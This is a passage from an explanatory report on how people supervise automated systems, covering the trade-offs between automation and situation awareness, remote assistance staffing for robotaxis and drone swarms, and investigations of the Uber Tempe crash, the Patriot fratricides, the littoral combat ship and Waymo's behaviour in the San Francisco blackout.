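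Both accounts predict late reactions to a failure, but they differ on how the work should feel. Driving studies have mixed results. In one study that both driving reviews include, people rated automated and manual driving equally hard after ten minutes. By 50 minutes, manual driving had come to feel harder, so they rated automated driving as much easier. Yet Vasta and Biondi cite three studies in which reactions slowed more quickly over time with automation than without it, and others with the opposite result.

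This may be partly because people respond differently to the same job. A driver who keeps trying to watch the road has the high workload Warm describes, while one who has given up watching has the low workload Young and Stanton describe. If a group contains both kinds of driver, their average rating can suggest a moderate workload that hardly anyone experienced.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

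Mica Endsley calls a related problem the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operator is to know what is going on and to take over successfully when needed. More reliable automation therefore fails less often, but each failure may be harder for the operator to handle.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues use the image of a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that three of them published with another researcher in 2014. It covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

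The meta-analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a rescue drone might photograph a hillside, mark the shapes that could be a person, recommend where to look next, and fly there. A system counts as more automated if it covers later stages, or does more of the work within a stage.

The experiments measured such different things that their results could not simply be averaged. One might record the seconds needed to find a fault, and another the percentage of correct decisions. The researchers therefore converted the results to ranks:

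1. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated.
2. They ranked the same systems by performance, workload or awareness. Systems that did not differ significantly shared a rank.
3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same order).
4. They averaged the taus from all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

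Suppose an experiment compares three drones, and only the most automated one leads to significantly better searches. The drones rank 1, 2 and 3 for automation and 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for performance, so tau is 0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
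| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

On average, more automation was associated with better routine performance, lower workload, poorer awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. The benefit for routine performance is the firmest result. The workload result is weaker, because workload fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Awareness declined in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

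Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A drone that shortens a search by ten seconds and one that shortens it by ten minutes can receive the same score. A small experiment may miss a real difference, which then counts as a tie. A designer can therefore use the meta-analysis to see the direction of a trade-off, but not to decide whether it is worth making.

The rescue service, for instance, would need actual times, because an average tau of −0.34 doesn't measure how many minutes a breakdown adds. Suppose a more automated drone saves two minutes on a normal search but adds 40 when it breaks down and the operator has to take over. On average, the service gains time only if the drone breaks down in fewer than one search in 21.

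The researchers also looked for the point at which automation becomes risky, using six experiments in which some systems only analysed information and others also chose the action. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that people cope much worse with failures when a machine chooses the action for them, and recommended keeping the operator involved in decisions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

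The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The explanation is still plausible, because a person who has to choose each action must keep track of the situation. But two experiments are too few to locate a boundary that applies across drones, aircraft and hospitals.

According to the meta-analysis, an operator can use attention freed by automation for other work, and awareness of the automated task may then suffer. Some of the harm would therefore come from how the operator or employer uses the free time. If the rescue service gives an operator three more drones to supervise instead of a lower taskload, the operator has less time to look at the first drone, and that drone's automation is only indirectly to blame.

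### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of these gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Among the four, more automation improved performance for airline pilots, worsened it for the military staff and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such results are a poor basis for designing a power station.

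Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped them test the plant's pressure relief equipment, and the researchers compared three degrees of automation with manual work. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the reverse of what the meta-analysis predicts. Workload and performance during failures did not change measurably.

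Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a faulty valve, and a more automated aid might help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to switch the aid off unexpectedly or make it recommend a wrong step.

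They also question the measure of awareness, which assessed whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could therefore score well while losing track of what the plant is doing.

The remaining objections concern what the experiment could detect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the benefit that more automation is supposed to bring along with its drawbacks. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own answers suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the process, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these answers little weight because performance had not changed.

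The objection about failure is convincing, but it also shows that "failure" can refer to either the aid or the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article listed what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, but they later described how crews dealt with the valve as performance under failure. Both descriptions make sense because the aid was working normally and the plant was not.

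The meta-analysis is similarly ambiguous because its assessment of performance counts only a complete breakdown as a failure. If a machine gives wrong advice and the operator follows it, the mistake counts as evidence of poor awareness instead. So the "awareness" result partly reflects how people perform when automation goes wrong.

The argument has since moved on to the definition of automation failure, which Skraaning and Jamieson hold is too simple in research and does not match what happens in industry. The rescue drone's search program, for example, may crash, which is obvious and requires the operator to fly manually. It may label a walker as a rock, and the operator then has to doubt a label that looks settled. Or every part of the drone may work as designed in fog that its designers never considered, and the operator has to realise that the search plan no longer suits the conditions.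 An operator might be good at handling one of these problems and poor at handling another.

The evidence so far supports the trade-off reasonably well for people with limited training on fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that nobody has demonstrated it for experts in complex plants, and their own results suggest that a reliable aid need not reduce experts' awareness. They have not shown that experts would cope if the aid failed, so an employer with experienced operators should test that case in a simulator instead of relying on either side's general conclusion.

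### Warnings and displays that show what the system is doing

The simplest remedy is to warn drivers early enough for them to respond. Inattentive drivers avoided an obstacle when warned five to seven seconds ahead, though those with only five seconds were less likely to check their mirrors and more likely to brake than to steer around it. Some researchers cited by de Winter and colleagues also propose that drivers pass a short alertness test before the car hands back control. This would suit a planned handover at a motorway exit better than an emergency.

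A display can also continuously show what the automation is doing and how close it is to its limits, which researchers call transparency. A driver who can see that the cruise control is braking as hard as it can doesn't have to wait for an alarm. De Winter and colleagues cite one simulator study and one road study that suggest such displays can improve drivers' awareness.

However, the extra information takes time to read. Porat and colleagues' graphs sped up diagnosis but reduced the number of drones operators could supervise, and Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling display distracted operators from drones that needed help. Both displays gave operators relevant information but took up some of the attention that automation had freed.

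Gong and colleagues cite a hospital evaluation of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. Its developers expected it to reduce workload, but staff reported a higher workload and fatigue from the alerts. Another study tested software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Diagnoses improved, which may make the software worthwhile for patients, but the radiologists' workload did not fall.

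### Automation that gives tasks back

With a delegation interface, the operator decides how much work to give the automation. In adaptive automation, software changes the division of work during the job, based on a schedule or on how the operator is doing.

In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had participants in a flight simulation steer and manage fuel while an automated system looked after the engines. Participants also had to notice when the automation failed, and during the first 40 minutes they missed most of its failures. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. Giving the task back to everyone at a set time worked about as well as giving it back only to those who had been monitoring poorly.

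Adaptive automation can also take work away at busy moments. In 2009, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had people supervise several simulated air and ground vehicles. One group had target-recognition software that was always on, while another had software that came on only when the operator began to miss changes on the map. Both groups noticed more changes and reported less workload than people without the software, and the adaptive version helped more. Operators with the adaptive version kept more of the work than those with constant automation but found it less demanding, perhaps because the help came when they needed it.

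Software can also detect signs that an operator has stopped paying attention. De Winter and colleagues cite three successful tests of monitors that alert distracted drivers. These monitors detect where a driver is looking, which is only a rough guide to what the driver has understood. They also remove some of the freedom that made the automated car attractive, since the driver can no longer read or watch a film.

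Practice with failures may help as well. In one of Young's simulator experiments, the automation failed without a clear warning just as the car ahead braked. Only 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time, but 36 of 44 did the second time. They may have learned to expect that particular failure, so the result does not show they would have handled a different one. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included training with failures beforehand, so some of the harm in those experiments may have occurred because the first failure surprised people.

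These remedies all use some of the operator's time. In the 1996 experiment, ten minutes of manual work in 90 minutes of flying was 11% of the session. The rescue operator with one new drone could easily spend that share of the time flying it by hand. With six drones, the operator is already busy up to 90% of the time and would have to leave some of them waiting in order to practise.

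## Field trials and fleets in service

Some organisations already put one person in charge of dozens of machines. Their records cover bad weather, broken equipment and shifts of several hours, which the laboratory experiments left out. But nobody controls the conditions, and companies publish only what they choose to.

### One commander and about 100 robots

The largest published test of one person's span of control comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme ended in November 2021 with an exercise in a mock town at the Fort Campbell army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that a single human can. One commander at a time sent small drones and wheeled robots to gather information around the town, find a high-value target and secure it.

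The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots and looked down on a miniature model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander released it in phases. Each phase consisted of "tactics", such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area, which resemble the plays in a delegation interface. The commander could also issue new tactics during the mission by pointing at a building and choosing what to do there.

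A program called the dispatcher then chose robots based on their equipment and how close they were to the place. The robots planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could replace one with a low battery. The commander could also pick a labelled group or individual robots, which gave more control but took longer.

Automatic assignment makes such a wide span possible because the commander attends to each tactic rather than each robot. If a tactic takes 30 seconds to issue and uses ten robots, the commander spends three seconds per robot. Having to select the robots one by one would remove most of that advantage.

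During the exercise, some of the robots existed only in a simulation that ran alongside the real ones, and the dispatcher assigned both kinds. In one session, the commander had to launch only simulated drones and picked them out individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander later described feeling "red lined" whenever they could not trust the automatic assignment.

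The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, the team had 91 real robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all working at the same time, because mock enemies disabled many of them and others blocked one another or came back for new batteries.

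### How 3% overload can be frequent overload

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from the previous 30 seconds of data. Their algorithm combines cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual components. Neural networks estimate the first four from a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that records heart rate, breathing and posture. The commander could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used a fixed average for the visual component. The total runs from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

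The algorithm classed 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%). These add up to about half an hour in 17 hours of data, but they came in short spells spread over eight of the 12 sessions, so the abstract's statement that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently" is still true. While the guests were watching, 16% of the estimates were in overload.

The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get simulated robots to accept orders. The number of robots explains little of the overload in other sessions either, as the table shows. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Adams and colleagues report.

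| Session | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm, indoors because of rain | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, guests' day | Second | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday, network failures | Second | Varied with each restart | 6.1% |
| 18 November, morning | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |

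The first commander was overloaded more often with 26 robots than with about 90, while the second showed the opposite pattern. Both comparisons are imperfect because the microphone data for 11 November are missing and another team's swarm was using half the town on 18 November. Even so, a manager could not have predicted which sessions would be hard from the number of robots alone.

The overload figure is rough. The researchers had trained the algorithm on people who supervised one simulated aircraft. The fixed visual value cannot rise when the display becomes crowded, so the algorithm may have missed some overload. The fixed value also keeps low scores from falling as far as they should, so the lack of detected underload is weak evidence that there was none. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. Stress raises the heart rate,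 which made the algorithm overestimate workload. On the guests' day, it reported high physical workload for a commander who was hardly moving.

The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the algorithm. The commanders gave ratings about every ten minutes, but on 17 November the experimenter was distracted and missed one when workload was high.

### The conditions of the exercise

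Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The exercise therefore shows what two experts can do with their own tools, but not how long a soldier or firefighter would need to learn them.

Finding people and objects was also easier than in a real town, because DARPA marked enemies, civilians and explosives with printed codes, similar to barcodes, that a drone's camera could read. The software therefore rarely needed a person to identify them. Adams and colleagues expect that the commander's workload would rise if recognition were less certain. Missing walkers carry no such codes, and the mountain rescue operator spends part of each interaction on doubtful pictures.

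The swarm's commander had help from other people, who watched for hazards in the field, changed batteries, looked after the dispatcher and told the commander which buildings to search. One person walked among the landed drones with a device that "revived" those the mock enemies had disabled. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. The commander's span of control was about 100 robots, but the number of robots per person is much lower if everyone is counted, as it was for the Air Force's drones.

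The exercise provides some evidence on fatigue, which the short laboratory sessions could not. Its sessions lasted between one and three and a half hours. On the guests' day, the commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours. The commander said that standing for much longer than three hours would have been too tiring, but that sitting would have helped.

In the last session, the two commanders shared the swarm, and each took one side of the town. One felt that this lowered the workload, but the other felt that sharing raised it because they had to tell each other about conflicting plans and determine whose order had caused what. The researchers recorded only the first commander's workload in that session, and it never reached overload.

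Adams and colleagues judge that the commanders completed their missions successfully. They did not test a smaller swarm or a larger team of commanders on the same mission, so the exercise shows that the arrangement can work but not that it is the most effective one.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system as coordinating larger groups in simulation, with teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision. Simulations tend to leave out the kind of problems that occupied the OFFSET commanders. On 17 November, for example, a day of strong gusts, drones began to fall out of the sky while the commander's display was receiving no data from them and colleagues were asking for them to be recalled.

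### Waymo's 43 cars per assistant

Robotaxi companies use wide spans of control every day. Their cars drive themselves, and remote assistants advise a car when it requests help but do not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

These figures imply a limit on how much help each car can receive on average. Seventy assistants work a combined 4,200 minutes per hour, or 1.4 minutes per car in the fleet. Waymo also reports over four million miles and 400,000 rides a week. If 70 assistants are on duty around the clock, they can spend an average of at most 11 seconds per mile and 1.8 minutes per ride. The true averages must be lower, because no one is busy every second and some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police.

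The 43 is a ratio of fleet to staff on duty, like the 12 drones per person in the invented company at the start. Cars that are charging or being cleaned rarely need driving advice. If the cars average 15 miles an hour while they are on the road, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. (The 15 is an assumption, and Waymo does not say how many cars are in service at once.)

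Waymo's assistants respond to requests instead of watching the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and a free assistant answers and then returns to a common pool. The car can reject the advice. One person could not watch 43 cars, because looking at each for five seconds would take more than three and a half minutes, and a car travelling at 25 miles an hour would cover a mile and a half between glances.

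An assistant who answers requests doesn't have to monitor the cars, but a car that misreads a situation with high confidence won't send a request. The assistant also starts each request without knowing what led up to it, and has to build that context from nothing. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context would be the main limit on fan-out.

The ratio can work in large part because the assistants form a common pool. Suppose requests keep assistants busy 70% of the time. If each assistant had 43 cars of their own, about 70% of requests would arrive while that assistant was busy with another car. If all 70 assistants shared all 3,000 cars, only about three requests in 1,000 would have to wait, according to the standard formula for such queues (Erlang C). The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently and that any assistant can answer any of them. Waymo's assistants may answer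 only the types of request they are certified for, so its real pools are smaller. The benefit also disappears when hundreds of cars request help at once.

Waymo's fleet has since grown. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the company recalled about 4,500 cars in November 2026, after recalling about 3,900 in June. At February's ratio of 43 cars per assistant, 4,500 cars would need about 105 assistants. If Waymo still had 70, each would have about 64 cars. The company has published no staffing figure for November, so February's ratio may be out of date.

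### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistants. Their published replies begin with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a maker of self-driving trucks. The table compares the seven replies.

| Company | Can assistants drive the vehicle? | Working hours | What the letter says about demand |
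|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No. They can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but have done so only in training | Nine-hour shifts | The car settles most requests before an assistant answers |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Typically 7.5 hours at the desk | Nothing |
| Zoox | No | Regular breaks, hours not given | The company tracks how busy assistants are |
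| Aurora | No | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | No | Just under seven hours of active work, with ten minutes' break for every 75 worked | The rate keeps changing |
| Motional | No | Not given | Static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to 6% |
| Nuro | No | Not given | Nothing |

None of the companies disclosed how often assistants intervene, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* notes. Only Waymo said how many assistants it had on duty, so there is no way to calculate a ratio for the others.

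Motional's percentages come closest to showing a trend, but they measure the mix of requests rather than the number. The share involving static obstacles would have fallen even if the total had stayed the same, with requests about other situations replacing those about parked lorries.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, so the public should know the rate. Waymo replies in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to its system's performance, because the car sends requests even when it could confidently proceed and usually resolves the situation on its own. Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but it gives no rate and calls the figures a trade secret.

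Waymo has a point that frequent requests may only mean a car is cautious. But a request that the car withdraws may still take up an assistant's time if the assistant has already opened it and begun to study the scene. The useful measure of the assistant's taskload is minutes of attention per hour on duty, including attention to withdrawn requests. A company could publish that figure without revealing which situations are difficult for its cars.

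Unlike the others, Tesla's assistants can take direct control of a car, if its software allows this, to move it out of a bad position. An assistant who is steering cannot help anyone else, so even a few such cases use up attention that could otherwise go to many short answers. Tesla says such cases are rare.

Zoox describes the most direct way of managing span of control. It monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, when they have too much to do, calls in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The number of cars per assistant can then vary with demand, so assistants don't have to handle every request from a fixed fleet. Zoox does not say how busy assistants must be before it acts.

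Markey's office also emphasizes the transmission delay, which averages between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds according to the companies. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters less when an assistant only advises a car that keeps driving itself. It is much shorter than the several seconds the assistant needs to look at the scene and reply, so it hardly affects how many cars one assistant can support. Wrong advice is a more serious concern. A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

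### The same ratio with different workloads

A staffing ratio doesn't show how often the vehicles request help or how long each answer takes. Two companies could both have 43 cars per assistant but very different workloads. If each car at the first company sends one request every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds, requests fill 18% of the assistant's time, and the assistant may struggle to stay alert through a night shift. If each car at the second sends two requests an hour and an answer takes 40 seconds, requests fill 96% of the assistant's time, so there is almost no pause between them and cars regularly have to wait.

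Outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's 70 assistants are fully occupied or include spare capacity for emergencies. The number of cars per assistant may rise because the cars have improved, but it may also rise because waits are longer or staff are busier.

Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of its assistants' answers, and its wellness programme assesses cognitive overload. Motional records how long it takes to connect to a car and resolve its request. None of the seven letters includes results from these measurements or any workload ratings by assistants.

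The shift patterns suggest that the companies treat fatigue differently. May Mobility requires a break after 75 minutes, while Aurora has 12-hour shifts with lunch and additional breaks. Waymo lets assistants log out whenever they are tired, and the software passes their work to others. Handing off work this way is easier in a large pool than in an office with three people on duty. Without data on errors late in a shift, nobody outside the companies can say which pattern works best.

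### Limits set by law

Some governments limit how many vehicles one person may operate. Under US rules, a person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which would make it easier for one person to oversee several drones.

Under the one-drone rule, a mountain rescue service in the United States could not have one operator fly four drones at once without a waiver. Without one, better autonomy could only lower the operator's taskload, even if the service wanted to save on staff.

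China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars in service would need 1,000 officers on duty, 14 times as many people as Waymo reported.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Zoox has a federal exemption for its unconventional vehicles that expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements, but the exemption applies only to Zoox.

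An inspector can easily check a fixed ratio by counting people and cars, but the ratio stays the same when the software improves or the weather turns bad. One person for three cars may be more than needed if each car requests help once a day, and too few if all three are stuck in the same flood. A regulator could instead limit how long a car may wait for an answer or how busy an assistant may be. To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need the request and response times that the companies declined to give Markey.

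## Accidents and breakdowns: how these designs have failed

After a serious failure, investigators can obtain details that companies rarely publish. They can study the recordings, interview the people involved and ask why the employer designed the job as it did. Official inquiries cover four of the five cases below, and the account of the fifth comes from the company itself.

### Inattention under low demand: Tempe, 2018

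On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The timings in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

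| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 min 25 s | The system signals that it is disengaging. The operator takes over three seconds later and soon switches it back on |
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The sensors detect the pedestrian, 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from emergency braking |
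| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Until then, a second employee in the passenger seat had noted events on a laptop. When the tablet made that task simpler, Uber gave it to the driver instead of making anyone's job easier, and told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

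The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed a second observer, whose presence would have reminded the driver of her duties. Yet an operator with more duties can still spend most of a shift only watching, and the tablet required nothing from this driver in the 19 minutes before the crash.

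The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, usually because it rarely fails. This fits the experiments on underload, but she did not turn to the show after a dull half-hour. According to phone records, it began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and may have learned to expect no trouble. She may also simply have broken the phone ban, which Uber seldom enforced. The company had a camera facing each operator but rarely reviewed the video, although occasional checks over 11 months had caught 18 operators breaking the ban.

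Several causes had nothing to do with the operator's attention:

- Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified the woman variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path.
- If preventing a crash required very hard braking, the software waited a second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the crash had then become unavoidable, it did not apply emergency braking merely to soften the impact.
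- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB also cites Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph and let Volvo's braking system stay on.

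### Too little time to check: Patriot missiles, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three aircrew.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was heading straight for them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

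The crew were responsible for the decision to fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little means of checking it, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

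Patriot's automation was meant to make it effective against fast attacks. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain that putting decision-making logic into the weapon lets operators handle more threats and engage them sooner. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is crowded and identification is harder.

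A Defense Science Board task force (2005) concluded that the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. By Hawley's count, the batteries made only 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft, even though this was only about one mistaken shot per 20,500 sorties. When real threats are this rare, even a low error rate can make many of the alarms false, and a crew trained to trust the system has no reason to expect so many false alarms.

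After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Because they were, the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready and destroyed the F-18.

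Either more time or a working IFF might have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's board found that the aircraft's IFF had a fault the crew did not know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF query. Planners had written the procedures for aircraft returning to base without accounting for the batteries' positions. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

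### Work left for a smaller crew: the littoral combat ship

The littoral combat ship is a small, highly automated US warship. The Navy intended it to need only a minimal crew, to lower operating and support costs, according to *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2013, the Navy sent one, the USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months to prove the concept. The crew had to operate the ship and keep up with tasks such as routine maintenance and training.

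Sailors averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, according to an unpublished GAO study obtained by Breaking Defense, a defence news site. This was despite the Navy adding ten sailors for the deployment and sending contractors aboard. Members of the engineering and operations departments slept even less.

These figures suggest that cutting the crew did not eliminate all the work the extra sailors would have done. Some of it went to contractors, and some came out of the remaining sailors' sleep. If each member of a crew of 50 worked two hours a day when they should be asleep, together they would work 100 extra hours a day, about as much as eight more sailors working 12 hours each. A budget that counts only the people on board would show the smaller crew as a saving.

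In *The Future of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the GAO reports that the Freedom's deployment showed that some of the Navy's ideas were workable, but that the Navy had yet to address risks in managing crew workload, training and maintenance. The ship spent more time in port than at sea, according to the GAO, which also lists mechanical problems among its main findings. An electrical failure briefly left the ship without power.

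The breakdowns make it harder to attribute the crew's fatigue to its size. Unreliable machinery creates repair work, which a larger crew could have shared, but the machinery would have been no more reliable. In a later review of the whole class, the GAO found two problems that more sleep would not have corrected. Essential equipment often failed, and the ships had not been shown to be capable of defending themselves if attacked.

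Sailors on other ships were tired too. The GAO reported in 2021 that only 14% of officers in the surface fleet got enough sleep. The Navy had assigned an average of 85% of the crew that its workload studies called for. Aircraft carriers and cruisers, which were not designed for minimal crews, also had too few enlisted sailors, according to Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*. How much of the fatigue came from automation and how much from habits common throughout the Navy therefore can't be determined from the Freedom's sleep figures. To separate the two, the Navy would have to compare similar deployments of ships with small and large crews.

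### Many requests at once: San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo writes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

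Many cars therefore sent requests for help at about the same time. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of assistants on duty, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

The job gave each assistant a wide span of control, which works only as long as few cars need help at once. If each car normally sends one request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, an assistant working without pause can serve 240 cars. If a blackout makes each car send six requests an hour, the same assistant can serve only 20. A company that had assigned 40 cars to each assistant would have ample capacity on a normal day but only half of what it needed during the blackout.

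Delays can also create further requests. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the assistance system treats every car as a separate case. The usual queueing models leave out this effect because they assume one machine's wait does not cause trouble for another.

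Limited operator capacity was only one of the causes. The dark traffic signals had already jammed the streets, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company did not adapt them to a larger fleet in time. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

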